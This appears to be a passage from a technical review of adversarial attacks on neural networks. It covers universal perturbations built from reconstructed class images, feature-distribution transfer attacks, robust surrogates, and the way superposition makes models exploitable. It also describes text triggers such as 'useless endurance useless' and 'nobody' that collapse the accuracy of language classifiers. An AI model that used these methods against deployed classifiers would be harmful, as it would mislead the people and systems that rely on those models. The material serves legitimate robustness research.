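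The same approach worked on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units responded to the word "nobody" and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly accepted that "the ladies are cooking". When Mu and Andreas changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model answered "contradiction", although the first sentence leaves open whether anyone else is cooking.

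A successful edit supports the description, but the igloo might also work because it is white or because it hides part of the corridor. A stricter test would paste in other white objects of the same size, and check that the igloo activates the chosen unit and that switching that unit off restores the original label. A failed edit is also ambiguous, since the unit may have responded as described while other units outweighed it. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof. They give a handful of examples but no success rate over many attempts.

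*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE, a method that removes the person from the process by using embeddings to search for natural images that cause errors when pasted as patches into other images. On a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, SNAFUE reproduced earlier attacks and found hundreds of further weaknesses that are easy to describe. Because the description comes after the attack, the search has already confirmed that the patch works, but it doesn't identify which property of the patch causes the error.

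*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) reports that copy-and-paste attacks are much easier when the original and target classes are related. The image then probably already has a fairly high score for the target class, so a small change is enough. A label change between unrelated classes would be stronger evidence that the attacker had understood the feature. The paper describes such attacks as possible but harder, and reports no known earlier copy-and-paste attack that worked regardless of the original class.

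## Reconstructed class images as stand-in data for an attack

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that fools a model on most images, so an attacker who has one doesn't need to pick a suitable photograph for each edit, as Mu and Andreas had to. Building such a pattern from reconstructed class images instead of real photographs is the most direct published way to use inversion for an adversarial attack.

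### Why a universal pattern needs images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* sets two conditions for the pattern v:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ r

Here k(x) is the label of image x, ξ (xi) is the budget and r is the desired fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes. Any change of label counts, even from a wrong label to the right one.

The method starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if x + v still has its original label, the method finds the smallest extra change that takes it across a class boundary, adds that change to v and cuts v back to a size limit. Each step starts from an image because the nearest boundary lies in a different direction for each one. The experiments used 10,000 photographs, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a limit of 10 on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. With only 500 photographs, v still changed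 more than 30% of the labels on GoogLeNet.

In the four-pixel classifier from the first section, darkening the left pixels and brightening the right ones by 0.1 each shifts every picture's logits by the same amount towards "right". This flips pictures that were narrowly "left", but pictures already labelled "right" keep their label, so the fooling rate can't exceed the share of "left" pictures. With 1,000 equally common classes, a pattern that pushed every image into one class would change 99.9% of the labels. The patterns found for GoogLeNet came close to this, sending most images to a few dominant labels.

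### From noise to class impressions

*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (Mopuri, Uppala and Babu, 2018) replaces photographs with class impressions, which are synthetic images that the target network confidently assigns to a chosen class. Each impression starts as random noise, and its pixels are adjusted to raise the logit of that class. MI-Face raises the confidence score instead, but that score can also rise because the logits of other classes fall, which tends to produce poorer images.

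During the search, the program randomly rotates the image by up to 5 degrees, rescales and crops it, shifts its colours and adds noise. This favours images that keep their score under small changes, as photographs usually do. The program stops each search at a confidence level chosen at random between 55% and 99%, so that the collection includes easy and difficult examples. It uses ten starting points per class, which produces 10,000 impressions in total.

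The impressions contain natural-looking fragments of their class, scattered over the image in several orientations. Mopuri and colleagues don't try to make the impressions realistic, because they expect the attack to work as long as the network responds to them as it would to real images.

### From impressions to a perturbation

The second stage trains a generator that turns ten random numbers into a pattern v, with every value between −10 and 10. Its first objective is the fooling loss:

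L_fool = −log(1 − F_c(x + v))

where c is the network's label for the impression x and F_c is its confidence in that label once v has been added. The loss is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 0.1 at 10%, so training concentrates on impressions that still keep their label. With this loss alone, the generator could learn to produce the same pattern every time. The diversity loss discourages that:

L_div = −Σ d(F(x + vᵢ), F(x + vⱼ))

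It compares the network's outputs for one impression under two different patterns and rewards a large distance d between them. The two losses have equal weight.

Three related methods are useful comparisons for this result. Fast Feature Fool, the earliest data-free method according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), uses no images and searches for a pattern that produces the strongest possible activations in every layer when it is the network's only input. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) improved on this by adding the pattern to random noise with the same average and range of brightness as the training photographs. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) trained nearly the same generator as the one above, with nearly the same losses, on 10,000 real photographs.

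The table shows average fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet photographs for six networks. Each transfer rate is an average over the five networks that the attacker did not use to build the pattern.

| Method | Images used | Objective | White-box | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise as the pattern | None | None | 10.3% | – |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | Strong activations | 56.6% | 36.0% |
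| Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu | Noise with matching brightness | Strong activations | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | 10,000 class impressions | Changed labels, with a generator | 76.4% | 56.1% |
| *Universal adversarial perturbations* | 10,000 photographs | Changed labels, image by image | 84.7% | 52.3% |
| *NAG* | 10,000 photographs | Changed labels, with a generator | 88.3% | 62.6% |

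The 76.4% average probably includes a copying error. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* gives the white-box rate for the network VGG-19 as 69.45% in one table and 72.84% in another. The lower figure is also the rate at which VGG-19's patterns fool a different network, VGG-16. With the higher figure, the average is 77.0%. The 84.7% that the paper reports for the method with real images is also slightly off, because the original results on the same photographs average 84.3%.

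### How much the impressions contribute

Class impressions outperform Fast Feature Fool by about 20 points and the improved activation method by about 8. The method also differs from Fast Feature Fool in its objective and its use of a generator, so class impressions may not account for the whole 20-point gap. Training the same generator with the same losses on noise images would isolate their effect, but Mopuri and colleagues don't report that test.

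*NAG* allows a closer comparison because it differs mainly in using photographs instead of impressions. Photographs beat impressions by about 11 points overall on the white-box test, but the gap varies from 2 points on a small network, VGG-F, to 27 on the much deeper ResNet-152. On ResNet-152, *NAG* reports a fooling rate of 61.5% with a thousand photographs and 87.2% with 10,000. The 10,000 impressions gave 60.7%, about the same as a tenth as many photographs, so an attacker who could collect a thousand suitable photographs would have gained nothing from inversion on this network.

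A small collection of images helps some methods more than others. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the original image-by-image method needed about 10,000 images to beat the activation approach.

The content of the images does matter when the objective stays the same. The improved activation method averaged 57.6% with no images, 69.2% with noise and 81.3% with real photographs from the training set. Some of the gain from class impressions therefore probably comes from what they show. (Even the version without images used 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop the search.)

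Patterns built on impressions transferred slightly better than those the original method built from real photographs (56.1% against 52.3%). The generator and its losses probably explain this, since *NAG* reached 62.6% with photographs. An attacker with several surrogates can improve transfer. When Mopuri and colleagues made impressions and patterns jointly from three networks, the patterns fooled the other three 68.5% of the time, compared with 52% to 61% for patterns from a single network. But all these networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so transfer to a model trained on other data could be much lower.

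### A closer test with text

*MINIMAL* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021) applied the same two stages to language models. Instead of a universal perturbation, the attacker uses a trigger, a word or short phrase that causes errors when placed in front of any text. To make a class impression, the program starts with "the the the" and repeatedly replaces words with ones that the gradient predicts will raise the model's confidence in the class. It then searches for a trigger that changes the model's answer on the impressions.

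To attack a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, Singla and colleagues used 300 impressions in place of 900 real examples. The resulting trigger, "useless endurance useless", lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6% to 9.6%, the same drop as a trigger built from real reviews. On negative reviews, accuracy fell to 8.1% with impressions and 7.9% with real data. Both searches replace words in much the same way, so this is stronger evidence that impressions can stand in for data than the comparison with Fast Feature Fool. The size of the drop is less impressive, because although the researchers say they excluded words that express sentiment, "useless" is plainly negative and may change how a reader understands the review.

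They also attacked a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The single word "nobody" reduced its accuracy from about 91% to 0.06% on pairs where one sentence does follow from the other. The search found this word both with impressions and with real data. Mu and Andreas had found the same word by describing a unit in such a model.

The impressions for this task were strings of unrelated words. Singla and colleagues found that these words tend to be strongly associated with one class in the training data, and that words with such associations also make effective triggers. Searching either the data or the model can therefore find the same words. Stand-in data may help less when a model depends less on single words. On a model that detects paraphrases, the triggers lowered accuracy only from 95% to 45% for one class and from 80.9% to 61.6% for the other.

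### Data impressions

A class impression has a single class as its target, whereas a real photograph of a cat usually gets some score for "dog" too. Nayak, Mopuri and colleagues (2021), in *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models*, take such similarities from the network's last layer. Each class k has a list of weights wₖ there, and the similarity of two classes is

C(i, j) = wᵢ·wⱼ / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

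After rescaling the similarities to lie between 0 and 1, the program uses them to draw random lists of confidence scores in which related classes tend to score high or low together. It then adjusts a noise image until the network's output matches one of these lists, which produces a data impression. A scaling factor controls how far the scores spread across classes. At very low values, nearly all the confidence goes to one class, and the result is a class impression.

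Nayak and colleagues trained the same kind of generator on both sorts of image, with the following fooling rates:

| Dataset | Class impressions | Data impressions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.3% | 96.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.1% | 96.5% |

These tests tie the gain to the images more directly than the ImageNet comparisons do. But each dataset has only ten classes, and the table has no result for real photographs or plain noise, so it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap the new images close.

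Nayak and colleagues also used the reconstructed images, called data impressions, to train small networks to copy a larger one's answers. On MNIST, the copy reached 98.8% accuracy when trained with impressions and 99.3% with real digits. On CIFAR-10, it reached 69.6% with impressions and 80.1% with photographs. The impressions were evidently better substitutes for simple images than for varied ones. An attacker could use such a copy as a surrogate, but anyone who can compute the gradients needed to make impressions already has the original model.

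### Taking the images from the perturbation itself

Newer methods do well without a separate inversion stage. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) noticed that different parts of a universal pattern resemble different classes. A network labelled one whole pattern "safe" but labelled enlarged pieces of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot".

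Their method, PSP-UAP, uses these pieces as training images. At each step, it adds random noise to the current pattern, cuts out ten regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles them and updates the pattern to produce stronger activations on them, giving more weight to pieces on which the pattern has had little effect. In tests by Lee and colleagues, these transformations weakened the attack when applied to plain noise but strengthened it when applied to the pieces, which suggests that the content of the pieces helps.

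On five ImageNet networks, PSP-UAP averaged a white-box fooling rate of 90.0%, compared with 73.9% for class impressions. On ResNet-152, where class impressions had done worst, their rate was 60.7% and PSP-UAP's was 85.7%. Three other recent methods, which start from random noise or artificial patterns, averaged between 84% and 88%.

The 16-point gap is less certain than it looks, because the figures for class impressions are the ones published in 2018. For the improved activation method, Lee and colleagues list 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, while Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu reported 63.1% and 71.4%. These differences of more than 25 points may come from different network weights or image processing, and rerunning class impressions could also give quite different numbers.

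The older results give little support to Lee and colleagues' argument that images optimised against a surrogate fit it too closely, so that the resulting patterns transfer poorly. If class impressions had that problem, they should fall further behind photographs on transfer than on the white-box test. Instead, they trailed *NAG*, which uses photographs, by about 11 points on the white-box test and only 6.5 on transfer.

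Real photographs still have an advantage when the attacker has the target model. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the strongest method using photographs averaged 96% on the white-box test, against 90% for PSP-UAP. When the attacks were transferred to other models, PSP-UAP led by 70% to 64%, though its rotations and other transformations may account for part of that lead.

An attacker who has the weights therefore probably doesn't need to reconstruct class images first. PSP-UAP still uses the information inversion would reveal, because searching for strong activations fills the pattern with pieces of the features the network detects. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) uses a universal pattern defensively, to protect photographs from malicious editing by image generators. Its data-free version trains the pattern on only random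 noise or jigsaw-like shapes, and makes the editing model treat any photograph as a chosen target image.

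## Pushing an input's internal features toward another class

The data-free universal patterns in the previous section raise activations of every kind, so the attacker has little control over the label. To get a particular label, an attacker can alter a picture until a layer's activations resemble those of the chosen class. The attacker needs a description of those activations, which early attacks took from a single example picture and later ones from probes.

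### Copying the activations of one picture

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source photograph s and an unrelated guide photograph g, and searched for an image x that solves

minimise ‖Φ(x) − Φ(g)‖² subject to ‖x − s‖ ≤ δ

Here Φ gives a layer's activations, and δ limits the change to any single colour value. With δ set to 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, the change was almost invisible. The search minimises the same mismatch between activations that Mahendran and Vedaldi minimised to invert features, but it starts from a real picture and uses the limit δ in place of their penalties.

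The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows why the guide doesn't appear in the result. The source is its original picture, whose columns add up to (1.2, 0.8). Suppose the guide's pixels are 0.9 and 0.1 on the left and 0.2 and 0.9 on the right, so its columns add up to (1.0, 1.1). Darkening each of the source's left pixels by 0.1 and brightening each of its right pixels by 0.15 gives the same sums, and the label changes to "right". The two pixels in each column of the altered picture still match, because the layer discards the guide's uneven pattern and the attacker doesn't have to copy it.

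For 100 random pairs of photographs, Sabour and colleagues altered one photograph, the source, to match the other, the guide, in the last layer before the logits of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. The network gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none of them the source's. The researchers then checked the attack by inverting the altered images' activations. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. In a similar test, 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide in representation space, so their activations resembled those of ordinary photographs.

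The attack gave much less control over other networks. On average, they misclassified 54% of the altered images, but usually not as the guide's class. An experiment with untrained networks suggests why. With δ at 10, the search closed 88% of the distance to the guide in the trained CaffeNet, and between 74% and 88% in versions with random weights. A close match therefore doesn't require learned features, and a second network may not share whatever made the match possible. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes a similar effect in SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing images. Adversarial noise can give any two images nearly identical SIFT descriptions.

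### From one picture to a class

According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), the first attack to use feature matching for targeted transfer was the 2019 Activation Attack, which pushed an image's activations towards those of one picture from the target class. It had little success on ImageNet, and the result depended on which picture the attacker chose. For example, a photograph of a fire engine also contains a street and a sky, and the attack copies their activations too.

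Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, used a probe instead of a single picture. In their Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), the attacker chooses a layer of the surrogate and trains a probe with two hidden layers of 200 units each to estimate the probability that an image belongs to one class. The attacker then connects the probe to that layer and uses the gradient to change the image's pixels.

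The basic version changes the image x by δ so as to

maximise p(t | Φ(x + δ))

where p is the probe's estimate, t is the target class and the usual limit on δ applies. A variant called FDA+ms also lowers the probability of the original class s:

maximise 0.8 × p(t | Φ(x + δ)) − 0.2 × p(s | Φ(x + δ))

FDA+fd instead rewards any large change in the activations:

maximise p(t | Φ(x + δ)) + η ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖Φ(x)‖

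The weight η is only one millionth, so the extra term probably steers the search only once the probe is almost certain of the target class and the probe's gradient has nearly vanished. At that point, the basic version has almost no gradient to follow.

### The 1,000-class test

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the attack on three ImageNet classifiers. They picked a random target class for each photograph and changed each colour value by at most 16/255. They used only photographs that both the surrogate and the target model had classified correctly. The table shows how often the target model assigned the target class. The momentum attack is projected gradient descent on the surrogate's final output, with each step partly continuing in the direction of earlier steps.

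| Surrogate | Target model | Momentum attack | FDA | FDA+ms | FDA+fd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 18.1% | 23.4% | 30.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 1.4% | 15.5% | 21.7% | 29.0% |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9% | 12.6% | 15.9% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 1.3% | 6.9% | 10.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the altered images still weren't classified as the chosen class. When transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, FDA+ms caused a misclassification 91.9% of the time but produced the chosen class only 23.4% of the time. FDA+fd caused fewer misclassifications (81.7%) but produced the chosen class more often.

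The momentum attack was also a weak baseline. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran a stronger version for 300 steps, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source model, randomly transforming the image before each step and blurring the gradient. With the standard classification loss, DenseNet-121 assigned the chosen label to 40.5% of images. Raising the target's logit instead increased this to 77.9%. The test images differed, but a gap this large suggests that much of FDA's advantage in 2020 came from comparing it with a poorly tuned attack on the output.

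### Which layer to attack

In a smaller test with ten classes, Inkawhich and colleagues attacked layers at many depths. The best layer gave an average targeted success rate of 34% for DenseNet-121, 18% for ResNet-50 and only 2.3% for VGG-19. For each surrogate, the best layer was the same whichever model they attacked. An attacker can therefore find that layer by transferring attacks between two models of their own, without contacting the target.

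The best layers are past the middle of each network. In DenseNet-121, the best layer is the last one in the third of four blocks. In ResNet-50, it is just before the end of the third of four groups.

To explain the result, the researchers measured how much each attack raised the target-class probability that probes read from each layer of both models. Attacks on early layers changed the early activations most. The disturbance grew as it passed through the network and caused many errors, but not toward a particular class. The momentum attack, which works on the output, strongly affected the surrogate's last layers but had little effect on the other model. Attacks on the best layers raised the target-class probability throughout both models.

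Inkawhich and colleagues propose that a network first builds features suited to the task, such as the parts that distinguish a goose from an owl, and then processes them in a model-specific way to produce scores. Early layers have not yet formed the classes, and the features in late layers are specific to the model, so the best layer for transfer lies at the transition between these two stages.

This account is partly circular, because the researchers locate the transition by the peak in transfer success, which the transition is supposed to explain. A separate sign of the transition is that agreement between the probes' class scores and the surrogate's final scores rose sharply just after the layer with the best transfer. So the layer where probes best predict the surrogate's answer is a poor place to build an attack that has to work on another model.

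Other attacks show a similar pattern. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) attacked successive layers of Inception-v3. The attack's success rose with layer depth at first, then fell markedly in the deepest layers, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

### Several layers at once

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues followed up with *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020), in which they raised the target-class probability at up to five layers and added the surrogate's own classification loss. They averaged each result over 75,000 attacks.

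| What the attack changes | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 19.4% | 20.4% |
| One layer and the output | 40.3% | 37.4% |
| Five layers | 38.6% | 44.4% |
| Five layers and the output | 57.9% | 50.1% |

The one-layer results are lower than the earlier FDA+fd results, perhaps because the follow-up used smaller probes of a different design. Adding the output loss helped because the one-layer attack often failed to produce the target label even on the surrogate. Targeting the model-specific last layers therefore works poorly alone but helps when added to the one-layer attack.

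The researchers also started from random noise and removed the limit on how much the attack could change it, which turns the attack into a form of class inversion. When the attack used four layers and the output of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 gave the chosen label to 65.8% of the resulting images, compared with 10.1% for projected gradient descent on the output alone. Probes can thus make a second model more likely to give synthetic images the chosen label, although the test doesn't show whether people would recognise the class.

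The attack also gives query-based methods a better starting direction. When transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, 100 queries to the target raised the success rate from 50.1% to 63.0%, and 2,000 queries raised it to 94.7%. With the momentum attack's direction as the starting point, the success rate reached only 13.0% after 2,000 queries.

### What the attacker needs beforehand

FDA's probes use only the attacker's own model, the surrogate. They give no direct information about the target, so the attack works only to the extent that the two models share features. In the main tests, Inkawhich and colleagues trained the probes on the same ImageNet training photographs that the surrogate and target had learned from, so the attacker also had the target's training data. Each class needs its own probe at each layer, so covering all of ImageNet takes 1,000 probes per layer, though an attacker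 interested in one class needs far fewer.

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* tests attacks when the surrogate and target share no training data. The researchers made two sets of 15 broad classes from ImageNet. The sets shared ten classes but no photographs. One set's "bird" class contained jays and magpies, for example, and the other's contained robins and chickadees. When the surrogate was trained on one set and the target on the other, the five-layer attack with the output loss succeeded 63.1% of the time, and 56.2% with the sets swapped. When both models were trained on the same set, the rates were about 78%. The momentum attack succeeded less than 12% of the time when the models were trained on different sets.

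So the attack doesn't need the same photographs, but this test still favours the attacker. Both sets came from one collection, and a target with 15 broad classes is easier to steer than one with 1,000. When surrogates trained on these small sets attacked a full ImageNet classifier, the success rate fell to about 12%. A surrogate with 20 broader classes raised it to 24%.

### Later transfer attacks

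Newer methods also change internal features, but usually without training probes. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024) start with a finished adversarial image and adjust it for a few more steps to change its features at one layer. They use gradients to estimate which activations support the target label and which support the original one, then strengthen the first group and weaken the second. The final image is the average of the images from these steps. The success rate for transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 ranged from 50.7% to 65.2%, depending on the initial attack. This is at least as high as the five-layer FDA result, though on different test images. For both networks, Zeng and colleagues use features from the last layer of the third block, close to where FDA worked best.

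A large benchmark gives feature attacks less consistent support. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, conclude that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing the final logits in targeted attacks. Their results show this clearly for only one method, Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes activations from unaltered images into those of the image being altered. When attacks made on ResNet-50 were tested on VGG-16, Clean Feature Mixup succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a logit attack and 11.5% for a method that fine-tunes features.

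Zeng and colleagues had measured 49% to 70% for the same fine-tuning method on a similar pair of models. Much of the difference may come from the random image transformations they added, which the benchmark's standard set-up leaves out. L2T, which uses only transformations, applied before computing the gradient, reached 80.5% on VGG-16 in the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't include FDA, so it doesn't show whether probes would still improve the best current attacks.

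All these figures are for attacks limited to changes of 16/255, and targeted transfer falls quickly as the limit shrinks. When Zeng and colleagues halved it, the success rate of one of their attacks from ResNet-50 dropped from 78.8% to 44.8% on DenseNet-121 and from 23.2% to 2.7% on Inception-v3. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, report that most targeted attacks barely transfer at 4/255. Researchers have also used directions inside language models to guide adversarial prompts.

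### Slightly robust surrogates

An attacker can improve transfer more simply by choosing a different surrogate. Springer and colleagues used published ResNet-50 models trained to withstand small adversarial changes. They changed each test image by up to 16/255 to raise the target class's logit. The table shows how often other models then predicted the target class. The training limit is the maximum L2 size of the changes the surrogate was trained to withstand.

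| Target model | Ordinary surrogate | Training limit 0.1 | Training limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, second version | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Springer and colleagues cite, for comparison, the published results of the five-layer FDA with the output loss, which reached 57.9% on DenseNet-121 and 43.5% on a version of VGG-16. A slightly robust surrogate did better on both without probes.

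To find out why, they reused Sabour and colleagues' objective. They altered 990 photographs to match the activations of each of ten guide photographs in the surrogate's last layer before the logits. They then compared the activations of the altered images and their guides in other networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In VGG-16, the average similarity was 0.33 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a training limit of 0.1 and 0.33 with a limit of 5. A match made on a slightly robust network therefore carries over better to other networks, while matches made on Sabour and colleagues' networks mostly had not.

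DenseNet-121 and the ordinary ResNet-50 already had a similarity of 0.67. This makes the two networks, which provide the best-known FDA results, an unusually easy pair for transfer, so the gains from probing them may not carry over to less similar models.

Springer and colleagues suggest that a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested. A network that is too robust doesn't use many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks rely on, so an attack built on it leaves those features unchanged. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) examines the same rise and fall in how well attacks transfer, using the similarity of the models' gradients and the smoothness of the surrogate model.

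The best surrogate also depends on how the target was trained. In Springer and colleagues' tests, attacks from ordinary networks did not transfer to strongly hardened classifiers, and success increased with the surrogate's robustness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that purifiers, which try to remove adversarial changes before an image reaches the classifier, share weaknesses. Images built to get past one purifier, with changes of at most 4/255, caused errors behind others 80.4% of the time on average, counting any wrong label as a success. The classifier stayed the same in these tests, so an attacker who also has to guess the classifier should expect a lower rate.

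## Predicting perturbations from the geometry of features

The attacks on internal features all use gradients to search for a perturbation, and researchers found only by trial and error which layers and surrogates make it transfer. An attacker who knew how a network arranges its features in representation space might be able to calculate the perturbation beforehand and judge whether it will work on a second network. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this for a small linear network, then looked for the same pattern in image classifiers.

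### Superposition and interference

A layer with d activations can have only d mutually perpendicular directions, and networks often have to encode more features than that. At the last layer, for example, ResNet-18 scores 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 word pieces from 4,096. Stevinson and colleagues count features as in superposition if they outnumber the dimensions, so that some directions overlap, but a decoder can still recover roughly how strongly each feature is present.

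Suppose feature i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 and is present with strength aᵢ. The layer's activations are then h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, and projecting them onto the direction of feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The first term is the correct reading. The sum is interference, the contribution of every other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to vⱼ. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are absent from any one picture or sentence, and a network can learn negative offsets that cancel what remains. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an attacker can defeat both protections by slightly activating many features that all push one reading in the same direction.

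*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first measured the connection between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial inputs. In its small networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers hesitated to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks this explains.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, on networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 activations and then rebuild them. When the features were rarer in the training data, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack, except for a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. Conversely, training networks to resist attacks left them with fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much interference as one trained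 this way.

### The best change for a linear network

The network of Stevinson and colleagues has two steps. An encoder W turns the input x into activations h = Wx. Each class k then has a read-out vector wₖ, whose dot product with h is the logit zₖ. To move an input from class j to class k, the attacker adds a change δ that widens the gap

zₖ − zⱼ = (wₖ − wⱼ)·Wx + (wₖ − wⱼ)·Wδ

The first term doesn't depend on δ. The second equals δ·Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ), where Wᵀ, the transpose of W, carries a direction in representation space back to the input. For a given length, a vector has the largest dot product with another when both point the same way, so the best change of L2 size ε is

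δ = ε Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) / ‖Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)‖

The change to input value i is proportional to vᵢ·(wₖ − wⱼ), where vᵢ is the value's encoder direction, a column of W. So an input value unrelated to either class will also change if its direction overlaps with wₖ − wⱼ.

In a simple example, a layer represents four classes with two activations. Each class has one input value that counts as evidence for it, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The directions for both writing and reading the classes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The input (1.0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) gives the activations (0.8, 0.5), because evidence for class 3 partly cancels evidence for class 1, and evidence for class 4 partly cancels evidence for class 2. Class 1 scores 0.8, class 2 scores 0.5, and the other two score below zero.

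To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker computes w₂ − w₁ = (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so with a budget of 0.2 the change is (−0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The input becomes (0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and the activations become (0.6, 0.7). The network now outputs class 2, although the input still contains the most evidence for class 1.

The original gap between the two scores was 0.3, and the attack shifted it by 0.4. Evidence for classes 1 and 2 contributed 0.2 of that shift, and evidence for classes 3 and 4, which are irrelevant to the question, contributed the other 0.2, so neither alone could have reversed the gap.

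If the network had four activations and four perpendicular directions, each score would equal the evidence for its class. The same change would give class 1 a score of 0.9 and class 2 a score of 0.8, so the answer would still be class 1. Even the most effective change of that size, about (−0.14, +0.14, 0, 0), would leave class 1 ahead by 0.02. A larger change could flip the answer, but only by giving class 2 the most evidence.

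Using two activations works only if the evidence is sparse. Even without an attack, the input (1.0, 0.7, 0.5, 0) gives activations of (0.5, 0.7), and the network misclassifies it as class 2.

### Discovered and calculated attacks

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, with sparse random evidence and several input values per class. They could recompute the true class after any change, so they didn't have to assume that a small perturbation preserves it. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent and compared the resulting perturbations with those the formula predicted. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with zero for random directions.

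The agreement is less surprising than it may seem. In a linear network, Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) is the gradient of the gap between the two logits. Projected gradient descent follows a weighted mixture of such gradients, one for each rival class, so its perturbation nearly matches Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ) when one rival is much stronger than the rest. Attacks without access to the gradient are a harder test. With 90 classes and a smaller budget, the similarity was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from queries and 0.55 for one that tries random square changes and keeps those that help.

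Varying the compression gives better evidence that superposition matters. The table shows how often the networks still answered correctly under attacks of L2 size 0.2.

| Size of the layer | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

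With one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempts produced an input that changed the answer while leaving the true class alone. In another test, the researchers kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Why an attack carries over

Suppose a second network has learned the four-class task but pairs the classes differently, with class 4 opposite class 1 and class 3 opposite class 2. It gives the original input the same scores, 0.8 and 0.5. The attack built on the first network leaves these scores unchanged, because the equal losses of evidence for classes 1 and 4 cancel, as do the equal gains for classes 2 and 3. The change that fools the second network is (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1).

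A third network might have the same arrangement of directions as the first, rotated by some angle. Rotation leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the original attack works on the third network exactly as it did on the first. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for any rotation or reflection. The attack depends on how the directions lie relative to one another, which the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine.

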